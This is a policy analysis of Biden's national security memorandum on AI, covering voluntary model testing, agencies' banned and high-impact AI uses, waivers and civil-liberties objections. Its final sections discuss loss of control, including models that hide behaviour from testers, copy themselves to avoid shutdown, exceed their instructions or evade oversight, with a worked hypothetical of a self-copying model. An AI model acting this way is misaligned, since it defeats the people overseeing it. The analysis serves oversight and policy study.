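Buchanan defended the voluntary design in his CSIS interview in December 2024. He said there was "no binding anything" from the institute, and that companies worked with it because it had knowledge they lacked. Engineers at AI companies had told him that they understood some parts of safety very well but had little expertise in others, such as how AI might affect biological risk, while the government had been thinking about biology for a very long time. The institute had also recruited well-known AI researchers such as Paul Christiano, and Buchanan said OpenAI and Anthropic submitted their models because of this expertise.

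The institute's place within NIST supports this bargain because NIST, as Buchanan stressed, is not a regulator. A company may be more willing to show an unreleased product to such a body than to a spy agency or a regulator that could punish it. The White House fact sheet gave public trust as the reason for the arrangement, because Americans need to know when they can rely on AI systems.

Brookings cited NIST's testing of facial recognition algorithms as a precedent. Since 2017, NIST has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to choose a product. In the interview, Gregory Allen similarly compared model testing to federal car-safety tests, which he described as voluntary but something all of a company's customers would want.

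Both comparisons share a flaw. A driver wants a car that will protect him in a crash, and a police force wants software that identifies the right person. But a firm that buys a chatbot for its help desk has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to make a weapon, because the harm would fall on other people. Customers will therefore push developers to test for reliability more than for danger. A developer may still want to test for danger to protect its reputation or because its staff are worried, but those pressures vary between companies.

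A better argument for a voluntary program is speed, because it needs no licensing system or new statute. The institute could begin with two companies while other developers decided whether to join. Buchanan also hoped to spare companies from facing 50 standards in the United States and 193 around the world. A common testing body could develop technical standards with its counterparts abroad, and ten nations with such bodies had met in San Francisco a few weeks before he spoke.

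There was also a legal reason for caution. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, discussed a 2026 proposal to give the government early access to new models and found it unclear what authority would let a president order companies to submit to vetting. Existing powers would allow a voluntary testing period. This uncertainty is a serious objection to the idea that Biden should have made the tests compulsory by memorandum. It is a weaker objection to compulsory reporting, because he had already used the Defense Production Act to demand safety results from companies, although that use of the law was controversial.

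### No power over the unwilling

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed the stronger role for the AI Safety Institute. But in the *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), FLI policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry called it "vital" for the government to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements.

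The objection to voluntary testing is that reckless companies can decline it, though careful ones will submit their models. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* raised this objection in 2026 against a later order by Trump, which set up another voluntary testing scheme. It said a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise warned that the later order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. These criticisms apply equally to Biden's scheme.

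Buchanan would presumably reply that the companies that mattered were cooperating. He had heard that the main companies were interested, but only two had signed by then. Their cooperation was valuable because a developer can still address a danger found in a leading model before release. But it depended on each company continuing to think the tests were worth the trouble, even when a rival was about to release first.

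The Trump administration returned to the same compromise with an order seeking voluntary review of new models. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the White House changed course after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. The order still disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

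The government has other powers, but they are poorly suited to the problem. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, blamed the episode on the lack of a trusted, standardized process for evaluating the claim behind the restriction and choosing a proportionate remedy. It also described the legal basis as unsettled, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. So even when a testing program has no powers of its own, alarmed officials may still intervene using a law written for another purpose, with no agreed test result to support them.

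### No money of its own

Biden provided no funding for these tasks, and Sullivan asked Congress for the money in his speech. Congress had cut NIST's research budget for 2024 from $890 million to $857 million. In June 2024, Szakal told the agency's advisers that NIST planned to set aside up to $10 million of the reduced budget for the institute (*NIST Budget Update*, 2024). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee that the agency had frozen hiring and cut back some programs, according to AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024).

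NIST had asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in the 2025 budget. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025), a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported that more than 90 groups supported the request, including OpenAI and the ACLU. A Senate committee had agreed to NIST's full budget request, while the House proposal fell $83.5 million short of it. Congress settled the matter in March 2025 by extending the 2024 funding structure until 30 September, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025). All of the institute's first deadlines fell before that extension ended.

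The NSA and the Department of Energy are far larger than the institute and might be able to fund the classified work on hacking and nuclear risk from their own budgets, but that would not pay for the institute's unclassified tests, guidance or yearly report. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* later judged the government's capacity insufficient for extreme risks from frontier AI and proposed a much larger center at the Commerce Department with its own high-security computers.

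The memorandum also didn't say what test results should worry the testers, a gap that more money would not have filled. This omission is harder to excuse than the lack of legal power, because Biden could have asked the institute to recommend a threshold without requiring companies to obey it. He told it to explain how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, but not how much help would be too much. The best defense is that the science was immature and a threshold set in 2024 might soon have looked arbitrary, but the institute could have revised it every year along with its report to the president. Without a threshold, the government and a developer could disagree about whether a test result was alarming, and the developer would decide.

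## The rules for agencies' own use of AI and the civil-liberties case against them

Agencies must evaluate the national security AI systems they use, because the AI Safety Institute does not evaluate the government's own systems of this kind. Their instructions are in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the AI Framework). It bans some uses of AI, allows other risky uses under certain conditions, and leaves the rest largely to the agencies' judgment. Civil-liberties groups thought the bans were too narrow and objected that the agencies would be checking their own compliance.

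The AI Framework applies only to the AI in a national security system, not to the whole system. If an agency adds a tool that predicts smuggling to a cargo ship database, for example, the rules apply to the tool but not to the database. The rules also don't apply when an agency is only testing a vendor's product to decide whether to buy it.

### The nine prohibited uses

The National Security Council's Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main security departments, approves the AI Framework and any changes to it. The first version forbids agencies to use AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing any of nine things, though most of the bans have a condition or an exception.

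| Agencies may not use AI to | Limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights, such as free speech | Applies only if that is the sole basis |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | Applies only if doing so is unlawful |
| Disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion, disability or a similar trait | Applies only if doing so is unlawful |
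| Infer a person's emotional state from data about them | Allowed for a "lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting staff |
| Infer a person's religion, race, politics, sexual orientation or similar trait from biometrics | Applies only if biometrics are the sole evidence |
| Estimate civilian casualties and collateral damage before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people |
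| Make the final decision on immigration status, asylum or entry to the country | None, but AI may still inform the decision |
| Issue intelligence reports that rest solely on AI output | Allowed if readers get sufficient warning |
| Remove people from critical steps in the president's nuclear decisions | None |

*Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) points out that agencies cannot get a waiver for a prohibited use. Department heads can prohibit more uses and must publish these additions, although they may put sensitive ones in a classified annex.

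The nuclear ban is the firmest. An agency may not use AI to "remove a human 'in the loop'" from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the ban beyond the launch. A warning center could use AI to pick out possible missiles on radar, but not to remove people from critical steps in warning the president. The clause does not address a system that misleads the person in the loop, a gap that matters for loss-of-control risk.

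Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* said the nuclear clause reaffirmed longstanding American policy. The clause may have mattered more abroad. CSIS thought American and Chinese officials had probably discussed the subject in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, renewed their commitment to the principle in Lima on 16 November, according to a Bloomberg report that Liang cited.

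### Uses that need safeguards

An agency has to review each existing or planned use of AI and decide whether it is high-impact. The general test is whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, people's rights, privacy or safety. The AI Framework also lists activities that agencies must presume to be high-impact if AI controls or significantly influences the outcome:

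- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action;
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another security threat, where this could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
- determining someone's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the United States;
- the uses that M-24-10 already lists as affecting rights or safety, if they occur in the United States, affect US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents) or bear on immigration;
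- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might turn out to be usable as weapons;
- deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code in risky ways without human oversight, spread by itself, or damage critical infrastructure;
- using AI as the only means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis.

An agency may do all of these things, including deploying self-spreading software, if it follows the safeguards. The clause on self-spreading software is another that bears on loss of control.

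In a collection of expert reactions that Just Security published the day after the release, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center gave facial recognition and social media monitoring as examples of uses the fourth item covers. The item has a geographic limit, however, and does not apply if an agency monitors the posts of foreigners abroad for purposes unrelated to immigration. The agency would then have to decide whether the monitoring meets the general test.

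The list covers only some military targeting. Software that labels a person as a threat, to help commanders decide whether to strike, fits the second item because the label could affect that person's safety. Software that picks out buildings or vehicles would be covered only if it met the general test. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons remain under Directive 3000.09. On the press call before the release, a reporter asked about the safety of AI targeting, which American forces were already using in the Middle East. According to the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), officials cited the directive, the forthcoming framework and a nonbinding declaration on military AI that about 60 countries had joined.

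### The minimum practices

Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to start following twelve minimum practices for high-impact AI, including systems they were already using. The first is a written risk and impact assessment. The agency has to state what the AI is for, show that it suits the task better than the alternatives, and describe how it might fail. It also has to check the quality of the system's data and whether that data covers the situations the system will face. If a company will not share its training data, the agency must at least get an adequate description of it. An agency should not use the AI if its benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks that remain.

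The agency must then test the system in realistic conditions. Someone not directly involved in developing it must also evaluate it, but only "to the extent practicable". The agency must look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, for instance by checking whether the system is much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

Several of the practices concern the people who use the system. The agency must train operators in the particular product and its likely failures, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. It must also establish who is accountable for decisions based on the AI and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. Once the system is running, the agency must keep testing it, have people review it periodically, deal with new risks, and send the riskiest uses to senior leaders for approval.

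Patel told Just Security that the safeguards broadly resembled those in M-24-10. She had not yet studied them in detail, but she welcomed the requirement to assess data quality.

### Chief AI Officers, boards and inventories

Each covered agency had 60 days, until 23 December 2024, to appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up an AI Governance Board if it did not already have them. The Chief AI Officer or a designee chairs the board, which includes senior officials responsible for privacy, law, cybersecurity, budgets, purchasing and the agency's main mission.

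Each agency must list its high-impact uses of AI every year and send the list to the president's national security adviser. Each entry must describe the use, its purpose and expected benefits, its risks, and what the agency is doing about them. Agencies must also have officials who oversee privacy, civil liberties and safety and who report directly to the head of the agency or the principal deputy.

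The Chief AI Officer has two duties that can conflict. The officer oversees compliance with the rules but must also "identify and remove barriers" to responsible use of AI and promote its benefits within the agency. The AI Framework also allows the officer to carry out the independent evaluation of a system. One person could therefore evaluate a system, chair the board that receives the evaluation, and waive the practices the system fails to meet. Even if that person acted honestly in all three roles, it would be hard to call the evaluation independent.

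### How a waiver works

A Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific AI application or component. The officer first has to assess the risks in that particular case and put the reasons in writing. There are three permissible grounds:

- following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations";
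- following it would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The first ground makes some sense because checking a system for bias can itself intrude on people's privacy. To find out whether a system makes more mistakes about Muslims than about Christians, for example, an agency might have to start recording people's religion.

A waiver lasts up to a year, and the AI Framework sets no limit on how many times the officer can renew it. Before granting a waiver, the officer has to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials." The word "or" appears to allow the officer to consult only the other officials.

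The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate waiver decisions. After granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must tell agency leadership immediately, and the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The officer must review every waiver once a year, and sooner if circumstances change significantly. CSIS saw these conditions as protection against excessive use, but thought the waiver power still gave Chief AI Officers considerably more authority.

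Privacy officers then have to describe every waiver in their annual reports, including its scope, justification and supporting evidence, as far as they can without exposing intelligence sources. Each year, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and, as appropriate, other departments tell the public how many waivers they have granted and how many are still active.

### One traveler, step by step

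Suppose the Department of Homeland Security buys software that scores arriving airline passengers by their travel history, payments, contacts and social media posts, and the software flags a visiting engineer as a suspected terrorist.

The department first has to work out which rules apply. The AI Framework covers the software if it is part of a national security system, and M-24-10 covers it if it is part of an ordinary border-control system.

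If the AI Framework applies, it bans the department from using the software to target the engineer solely because he criticized American foreign policy online. The department may consider those posts alongside another factor, such as an unusual route through three countries. An officer, rather than the software, must make the final decision to refuse him entry.

The flag is clearly high-impact, because labeling someone a suspected terrorist is on the list and the label could affect his liberty and entry to the country. The department therefore has to complete the risk assessment and realistic tests before using the software. It also needs an independent evaluation if practicable.

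Testing matters because terrorists are rare. Suppose a million passengers include ten terrorists, and the software catches nine but wrongly flags one innocent passenger in every thousand. It will flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged passengers will be a terrorist. An officer who does not know this may treat a flagged passenger as a likely terrorist. Training and precautions against automation bias are supposed to prevent that mistake.

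Suppose the department learns, before it has finished testing the software, that an attack may come next week. Its Chief AI Officer could waive the testing requirement on the ground that waiting would be an unacceptable impediment to a critical operation. The officer could also waive the independent evaluation, the bias checks or even human oversight, if the risk assessment supported it. The department would still have to include the software in its inventory, count the waiver and leave the final decision on entry to a person.

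The ban on final decisions may not help an American citizen much if the software flags her. It covers immigration and entry, but not adding someone to a watchlist or singling her out for a search. If the officer had waived human oversight, the AI Framework alone would not require anyone to check the flag before the department acted on it. The Constitution, other laws and the department's own rules would still apply.

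### Whether the bans are too narrow

In July 2024, three months before the memorandum's release, twelve civil-liberties groups, including the ACLU, the Brennan Center and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote to Sullivan and Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff. In their letter, published by the Brennan Center (2024), they argued that AI could expand and automate intrusive programs that agencies had never properly tested. They wanted Biden to ban or heavily restrict uses such as mass surveillance, emotion recognition, risk scoring, predictive policing and the selection of military targets. He banned emotion recognition, with an exception, and mostly put conditions on the rest.

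Patrick Toomey of the ACLU told Just Security that the bans were narrow and often weakened by qualifications. His main example was the word "solely" in the ban on targeting people for exercising their constitutional rights. He said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long evaded similar restrictions by citing some additional reason, however vague. Patel made the same objection. Under this wording, an agency that tracks the organizers of a march only because they organized it breaks the rule, but it can argue that the rule no longer applies if it adds that one of them recently rented a van.

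The phrase "intent or purpose" creates another gap. Software trained on biased arrest records might wrongly flag members of one religion three times as often as everyone else without anyone intending it. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, raised this problem with the declaration on military AI, which the AI Framework requires agencies to follow in military uses. He told Just Security that the test should be whether a technology may result in unlawful discrimination, whatever its users intend.

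The safeguards for high-impact uses provide a partial answer, though they don't address the word "solely". They require agencies to look for both intended and unintended bias, so the software trained on arrest records should fail its tests. This works only if the agency classifies the use as high-impact and does not waive the bias checks.

Two of the bans cover only conduct that was already unlawful, so an agency that was obeying the law did not have to change anything to comply with them. An official on the press call conceded that the bans were "not surprising", according to the White House transcript. A clear list may still help an employee who wants to object to an order, because she can point to a specific rule.

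Some experts were more positive. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, told Just Security that he was encouraged to see any prohibited uses at all, particularly emotion detection. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which he had worked on at the White House, had made an exception for national security. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the policy struck a good balance between limits and rapid adoption.

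Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute had the opposite worry to the civil-liberties groups. He told Just Security that China would not respect American limits, and that officials should keep checking whether the lists restricted useful work too much. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) criticized NSM-25 more harshly, saying it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". That charge would fit the AI Framework's instruction that Chief AI Officers promote equity and inclusion in how agencies govern AI.

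The text supports Toomey's and Patel's objection. Every ban requires intent, and only the bans on final immigration decisions and on removing people from nuclear decisions have no other condition or exception.

### Whether agencies are left to police themselves

The ACLU also objected that the policy would let agencies "police themselves", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Miller's *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (2024) reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, another signatory of the July letter, agreed that the policy relied too much on self-policing. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) also found no clear requirement for independent oversight.

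Patel gave the best evidence for this objection. The Department of Homeland Security already had civil rights and privacy offices, but she told Just Security that they had consistently failed to stop serious abuses, such as religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed the offices' weak legal powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders. The AI Framework relies on the same kind of office. It tells department heads to give oversight officials enough information, expertise and money, but does not give those officials the power to stop a project.

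Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had advised Biden's National Security Council, described a "double black box" in which agencies use hard-to-understand algorithms in secret operations. She told Just Security that officials working in secret especially need to justify their decisions to people outside the operation. She suggested that the National Security Council lead an interagency review of high-impact uses of AI, similar to the reviews reportedly held for targeted killings.

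The administration would answer that the White House monitors agencies' use of AI. The national security adviser is told of each waiver within three days and receives the inventories every year. This is a useful check on an office acting without the president's knowledge, but it offers little protection when the president wants the program to go ahead.

Deeks also noted that the memorandum did not require agencies to report anything to Congress. Toomey similarly complained that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Both were right about the wording, but the AI Framework does provide for indirect reporting of waivers. Under the framework, privacy officers are to include waivers in reports that a 2007 law already requires them to send to committees of Congress and to the board. Outsiders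 could therefore learn about a waiver, though probably months after the decision, and they would have no power to reverse it.

Toomey and the other critics were right that nobody outside the executive branch has to approve anything. Biden could not have fixed this completely by himself because, as the July letter acknowledged, he would have needed to work with Congress to expand the board's jurisdiction and resources. But he could have ordered agencies to send the board their full inventories, as far as the law allowed, and he did not.

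### Whether the waivers are too broad

The July letter accepted that agencies might sometimes need waivers, but it asked Biden to allow them only when strictly necessary and for a limited time. The one-year term partly meets the request for a time limit, although an officer can keep renewing a waiver.

The first request was less successful because the White House (2024) let agencies weigh safeguards against their critical missions. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, concluded in Just Security that the executive branch "is not tying its hands".

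The best argument for waivers is that some emergencies leave no time for an independent evaluation. If soldiers are under rocket fire and a new tool could locate the launchers, a commander cannot wait weeks to use it. But an emergency justifies a waiver of days or weeks, with a review soon afterwards. The AI Framework allows waivers to last a year and does not limit them to emergencies. It also does not define "unacceptable", so an "unacceptable impediment" could be a delay during an attack or a test that would set an important project back six months. The officer does have to explain the choice in writing.

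The objection that the waivers are too broad is sound, but it also applies to Biden's civilian policy. The Brennan Center noted that M-24-10 gave civilian agencies wide discretion to waive safeguards without external review. Those agencies did have to report their waivers to OMB and generally disclose them to the public, so the national security rules were weaker mainly on public disclosure.

### What the public can find out

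Patel told Just Security that agencies would do nearly all of this work "behind closed doors". The public would not know which programs came under the AI Framework and which under M-24-10. She was waiting to see how much detail the privacy officers' reports would contain, because similar reports had often contained little. EPIC also said the transparency requirements gave few specifics.

The AI Framework's rules are public, departments must publish any categories they add, and privacy officers must make their oversight reports as public as secrecy allows. Some secrecy is necessary. If an agency published the exact signs its software uses to identify smugglers, smugglers would avoid them.

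The waiver counts are a much weaker form of disclosure. Suppose the intelligence agencies report 14 waivers, nine of them active. A reader cannot tell whether officers waived a training course for a translation tool or human oversight for software that labels people as terrorists. A low number would not be reassuring either, because a single waiver could cover software that screens millions of travelers. A breakdown by the practice waived and the broad kind of system would be far more useful and would rarely need to reveal a secret. The text supports Patel and EPIC on this point, since it does not require agencies to publish their inventories or their reasons for granting waivers.

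### The person the software gets wrong

Toomey's last objection was that people harmed by an AI system might never learn of it or have a way to challenge it. He told Just Security that the memorandum, unlike M-24-10, provided for neither notice nor redress. He accepted that the details might depend on the circumstances, but argued that these protections should not disappear whenever national security is involved.

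The AI Framework provides notice and appeal protections for the government's own staff. If AI contributes to a decision to deny an employee a promotion or access to classified information, the agency has to notify her, as far as the law and its policies allow. Where practicable, it also has to give her a way to appeal to a person. The Framework could have extended these protections to the engineer at the airport, but it does not.

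The government has good reason not to warn a real terrorist that it suspects him, but that reason does not apply to everyone. Once the department has questioned the engineer and sent him home, he already knows that something went wrong. The department could then let him request a human review of his case without revealing how the software works. The AI Framework comes close to this with its request that agencies consider having their oversight officials ensure adequate procedures for complaints and redress. But the engineer would have to guess that software was involved, and the AI Framework gives him no right he could enforce in court.

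Toomey's comparison with the civilian rules later became somewhat weaker. The ACLU reported that OMB's updated guidance for civilian agencies had dropped the express requirement to notify people of adverse decisions by AI, although it kept remedies and appeals.

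## How far the memorandum addressed loss of control

Toomey's complaint about notice and redress assumes that an agency controls its software but may misuse it. Other people worry that software could escape the control of both the agency and the company that built it. Several clauses of NSM-25 and a few in the AI Framework relate to that danger, although neither document contains the phrase "loss of control". Some of these clauses require less than they first appear to.

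### Autonomy as a subject for testing

Section 3.3(c) addresses loss of control most directly, by including "system autonomy" among the subjects of the institute's tests. The memorandum does not define autonomy, so the institute could decide what to measure. A narrow test would time how long a model can work on a programming job before it gets stuck, while a broader one would check whether the model can rent a server, copy its own weights onto it and keep running there.

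The public text assigns testing for this risk only to the institute. It was reasonable not to order classified tests as well, because the government doesn't have the kind of secret knowledge about autonomy that it has about warheads. But the decision left the subject entirely to a new body with very little money.

Section 3.3(e)(i) is more specific. It required the institute to assess, in its first round of tests, whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the building and deployment of other models with dangerous abilities. Safety researchers distinguish between a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do unasked). Both of Biden's instructions concern capabilities, so the tests would reveal very little about whether a model would do these things unasked.

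Capability and propensity need different tests. To measure capability, a tester orders the model to attack a simulated network and records how far it gets. To measure propensity, the tester gives the model an ordinary job on the same network, puts some machines off limits, and counts how often the model breaks into them anyway. Deception is harder to test, because a model that can recognize a test may behave well until the test is over. Biden did not ask for a test of deception, but he did ask the institute to report each year on whether its methods were adequate, and to report honestly it would have had to raise this problem.

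The word "malicious" is also a problem. An agent that copies itself to another server to avoid a shutdown may only be trying to finish its assigned task, so a strict reader could exclude it from the test. A sensible tester would include it, and Biden allowed this by adding "other risks identified by AISI" to the list, but he didn't require the institute to look for such behavior.

The clause on automation matters because a model that can do AI research might improve its successors faster than people can check them. The memorandum covers only part of that danger, namely models building other models that can help with attacks or weapons. It provides for testing of this ability but does not limit its use. In September 2026 Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, went much further and called for pressure on AI companies to limit "recursive self improvement" immediately,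 according to a headline on the institute's website.

The rest of section 3.3 leaves out autonomy. It required the institute to write guidance for developers on five topics, including how to measure a model's ability to help with biological weapons or automate hacking. None of the five covers how to measure autonomy in general or how to keep a model under control. The list is open-ended, so the institute could have added the subject, but developers would not have learned what the government meant by "system autonomy" from the topics Biden required.

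The instruction on warning developers has a similar gap. It applies when an agency finds that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", which implies that someone is using the model to cause the harm. If the institute found a model that nobody could reliably shut down, it would surely tell the developer, but it would have to interpret the instruction broadly to do so.

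The benchmarks Biden requested for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning are useful for assessing loss of control, though the connection isn't obvious. Caleb Withers wrote in his notes for CNAS that frontier models struggled to stay "on track" during long tasks, losing coherence or repeating themselves. He thought progress on this weakness could transform autonomous hacking and weapons research. An agent that soon loses track of its plan can't do much with a stolen server, so such progress would also remove a natural barrier to escape.

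### What the borrowed definitions bring in

NSM-25 borrows its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and that definition mentions "the evasion of human control or oversight". This language has an effect only where the memorandum uses the term "dual-use foundation model", which it does in its guidance and warnings to developers and in a rule on agencies that release models trained on biological or chemical data.

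The order to test models applies to "frontier AI models", a different term whose definition does not mention evasion. The definition of a dual-use foundation model sets which models the institute's guidance should cover, but it does not require anyone to test a model for evasion.

The wording doesn't specify whether the model or its user does the evading. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like the institute is part of the Commerce Department, took it to mean the model. NTIA's *Glossary*, part of a report on models with openly released weights, says in a footnote that the clause refers to the "as-yet speculative risk" of AI systems evading human control, for instance through deception or by replicating themselves. NTIA thought serious harm would require abilities beyond those of known systems and wider permissions than people were then giving them.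 It added that openly released models make the risk harder to assess, because anyone can remove superficial safeguards and run the model with more permissions than its developer intended. But it judged work on AI agents too immature to discuss the risk in more depth.

This is the clearest sign of how the department responsible for testing understood loss of control. Its officials knew about the risk and had a reasonable idea of how it might happen, but they put it in a footnote. Paul Scharre had taken a similar view of the executive order in his notes for CNAS (2023), calling all three dangers in the definition "somewhat speculative" but adding that the best models already showed early signs of the abilities involved.

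The executive order also defines AI red-teaming to include searching for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which would describe a test for propensity well. However, NSM-25 mentions red-teaming only once, in the instructions for the Department of Energy's nuclear and radiological tests.

Another part of Biden's 2023 executive order went further, requiring large developers to report the results of any tests they had run on a model's potential to replicate or spread itself. NSM-25 did not repeat that requirement, which ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation also left the memorandum referring to definitions in an order that was no longer in force. The memorandum made no provision for this, but an agency could reasonably have kept using the definitions, because the memorandum borrowed their wording and did not need the order to stay in force.

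### Research, self-spreading software and nuclear decisions

Section 3.3(h) directs eight departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the NSA and the National Science Foundation, to prioritize research on AI safety. The memorandum's definition of AI safety covers "unintended behavior", so research on loss of control qualifies. It lists interpretability and formal methods as examples. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might one day let researchers see that a model is concealing something even when its answers look honest. Formal methods use mathematical proofs to show that software stays within stated limits. Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model as a whole, but engineers can prove properties of the software around it, such as that an agent cannot send data out of its sandbox.

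These are the right subjects, and in the long run this may be the memorandum's most valuable clause on loss of control. It is also one of the weakest as an order, because agencies must give priority to safety research "as appropriate", the research "may include" the listed subjects, and there is no deadline or budget. An agency could comply by studying only how to label fake videos, which is on the same list. Bill Drexel of CNAS singled out the research on how people and AI systems interact, because the history of automation suggests that problems with this interaction are a major source of accidents. He was probably right about accidents so far, but a system that conceals its behavior is a different problem.

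The White House's AI Framework comes closest to addressing loss of control in its rule on self-spreading malicious software, which it allows under safeguards. The rule applies only to software "designed" to behave this way, so it covers a cyberweapon that an agency builds to spread but not an ordinary maintenance agent that starts spreading without being told to, the case that people worried about loss of control have in mind.

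The ban on removing people from critical steps in the president's nuclear decisions is much firmer, but it only stops an agency from handing those steps to a machine. Suppose that warning software wrongly reports incoming missiles, and an officer with eight minutes to decide passes the report on. This would not break the rule, because the officer was involved throughout. The Framework's training against automation bias might help her doubt the warning, but it would help less if the software had also altered the data she would use to check it.

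### The nine risks of the agencies' own AI

Section 4.2(c) lists the risks agency heads must monitor, assess and reduce in their own use of AI. The table gives all nine, with the cause the memorandum attributes to each.

| Risk | Where the trouble comes from |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Unintended effects of using AI; no cause given |
| Privacy harms | The way people design, develop and operate AI |
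| Discrimination and bias | Use of AI that leads to unlawful or harmful treatment |
| Inappropriate use | Operators who do not understand the system's limits |
| Lack of transparency | Poor documentation, and the secrecy of the work |
| Lack of accountability | Weak training, guidance and discipline |
| Data spillage | A system that reveals its training data, by accident or because someone tricks it |
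| Poor performance | Bad training, or use on tasks the system was not trained for |
| Deliberate manipulation and misuse | Foreign states and other hostile actors |

None of these risks is that of a system pursuing aims its operators did not give it. "Physical safety" could include any resulting injuries, and "poor performance" might cover an agent that misunderstands its task. But an agent that evades its operators may be performing extremely well, so a manager who checks for low accuracy would find nothing wrong.

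The Framework tells agencies to look for further risks in their own circumstances, so an agency could add loss of control to its list, but nothing on the list prompts it to. Biden included autonomy among the things to test for in commercial models, but left it off the list of things to watch for when the government runs those models with access to secret networks and weapons data. The omission is hard to defend because government use is the more dangerous setting.

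The memorandum's rules on computer security follow the same pattern. It defines AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage, and it gave the NSA 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems, to reduce risks from malicious actors. Some protections that keep a spy from copying a model's weights may also keep the model from copying them out. But that benefit is accidental, and defenses designed only against outsiders can miss a threat from the model itself.

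Under the public text, no finding obliges a company to pause development or an agency to shut down a system. The closest provision is the Framework's instruction not to use a system that fails its tests or whose benefits do not outweigh its risks, which applies before deployment. For military uses, the Framework also requires agencies to follow the 2023 declaration on military AI, which calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. Critics of the memorandum tend to overlook this real protection, but it is limited to military uses and rests on a nonbinding declaration that the Framework mentions in a single sentence. NSM-25 itself has no counterpart to the "controllability" that Trump's NSPM-11 later called for.

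The memorandum sets no threshold for when test results count as dangerous, including results on autonomy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Trump's order of 2 June 2026 later authorized the NSA to decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model". That threshold determines which models the government asks to see, not when a model is too dangerous to release.

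Finally, the public text does not make any office responsible for tracing the copies of an escaped system, warning the owners of infected machines or deciding whether to disconnect a network. The classified annex might contain a plan, but it mainly concerns adversaries, so any plan there is more likely to cover a Chinese system than an American one that has escaped its operators' control.

### One model under two sets of rules

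Suppose a company builds a model that is unusually good at finding and repairing software flaws. The company volunteers it for testing before release. The institute puts the model in an isolated copy of an office network and tells it to break in. The model succeeds in three hours without help and, when asked, copies itself to a second machine.

The tests were meant to identify capabilities such as autonomous hacking and self-copying. If the institute found these in a model, it would tell the company and the national security adviser. The company could then train the model to refuse requests to attack other people's systems, and release it. Everyone would have done what the memorandum asked, even if the model also tended to exceed its instructions when a task was difficult. The testers might notice this tendency in the logs, but they had no instruction to look for it.

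Six months later, an intelligence agency wants to use the model as an autonomous agent to monitor its network and fix security holes. Section 3.3(d) removes the institute from the process at this point. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET feared that the division of testing would confuse vendors, who might complain to the institute when a government buyer withdrew their products. More seriously, the people who saw the model copy itself may have no part in deciding what access it gets.

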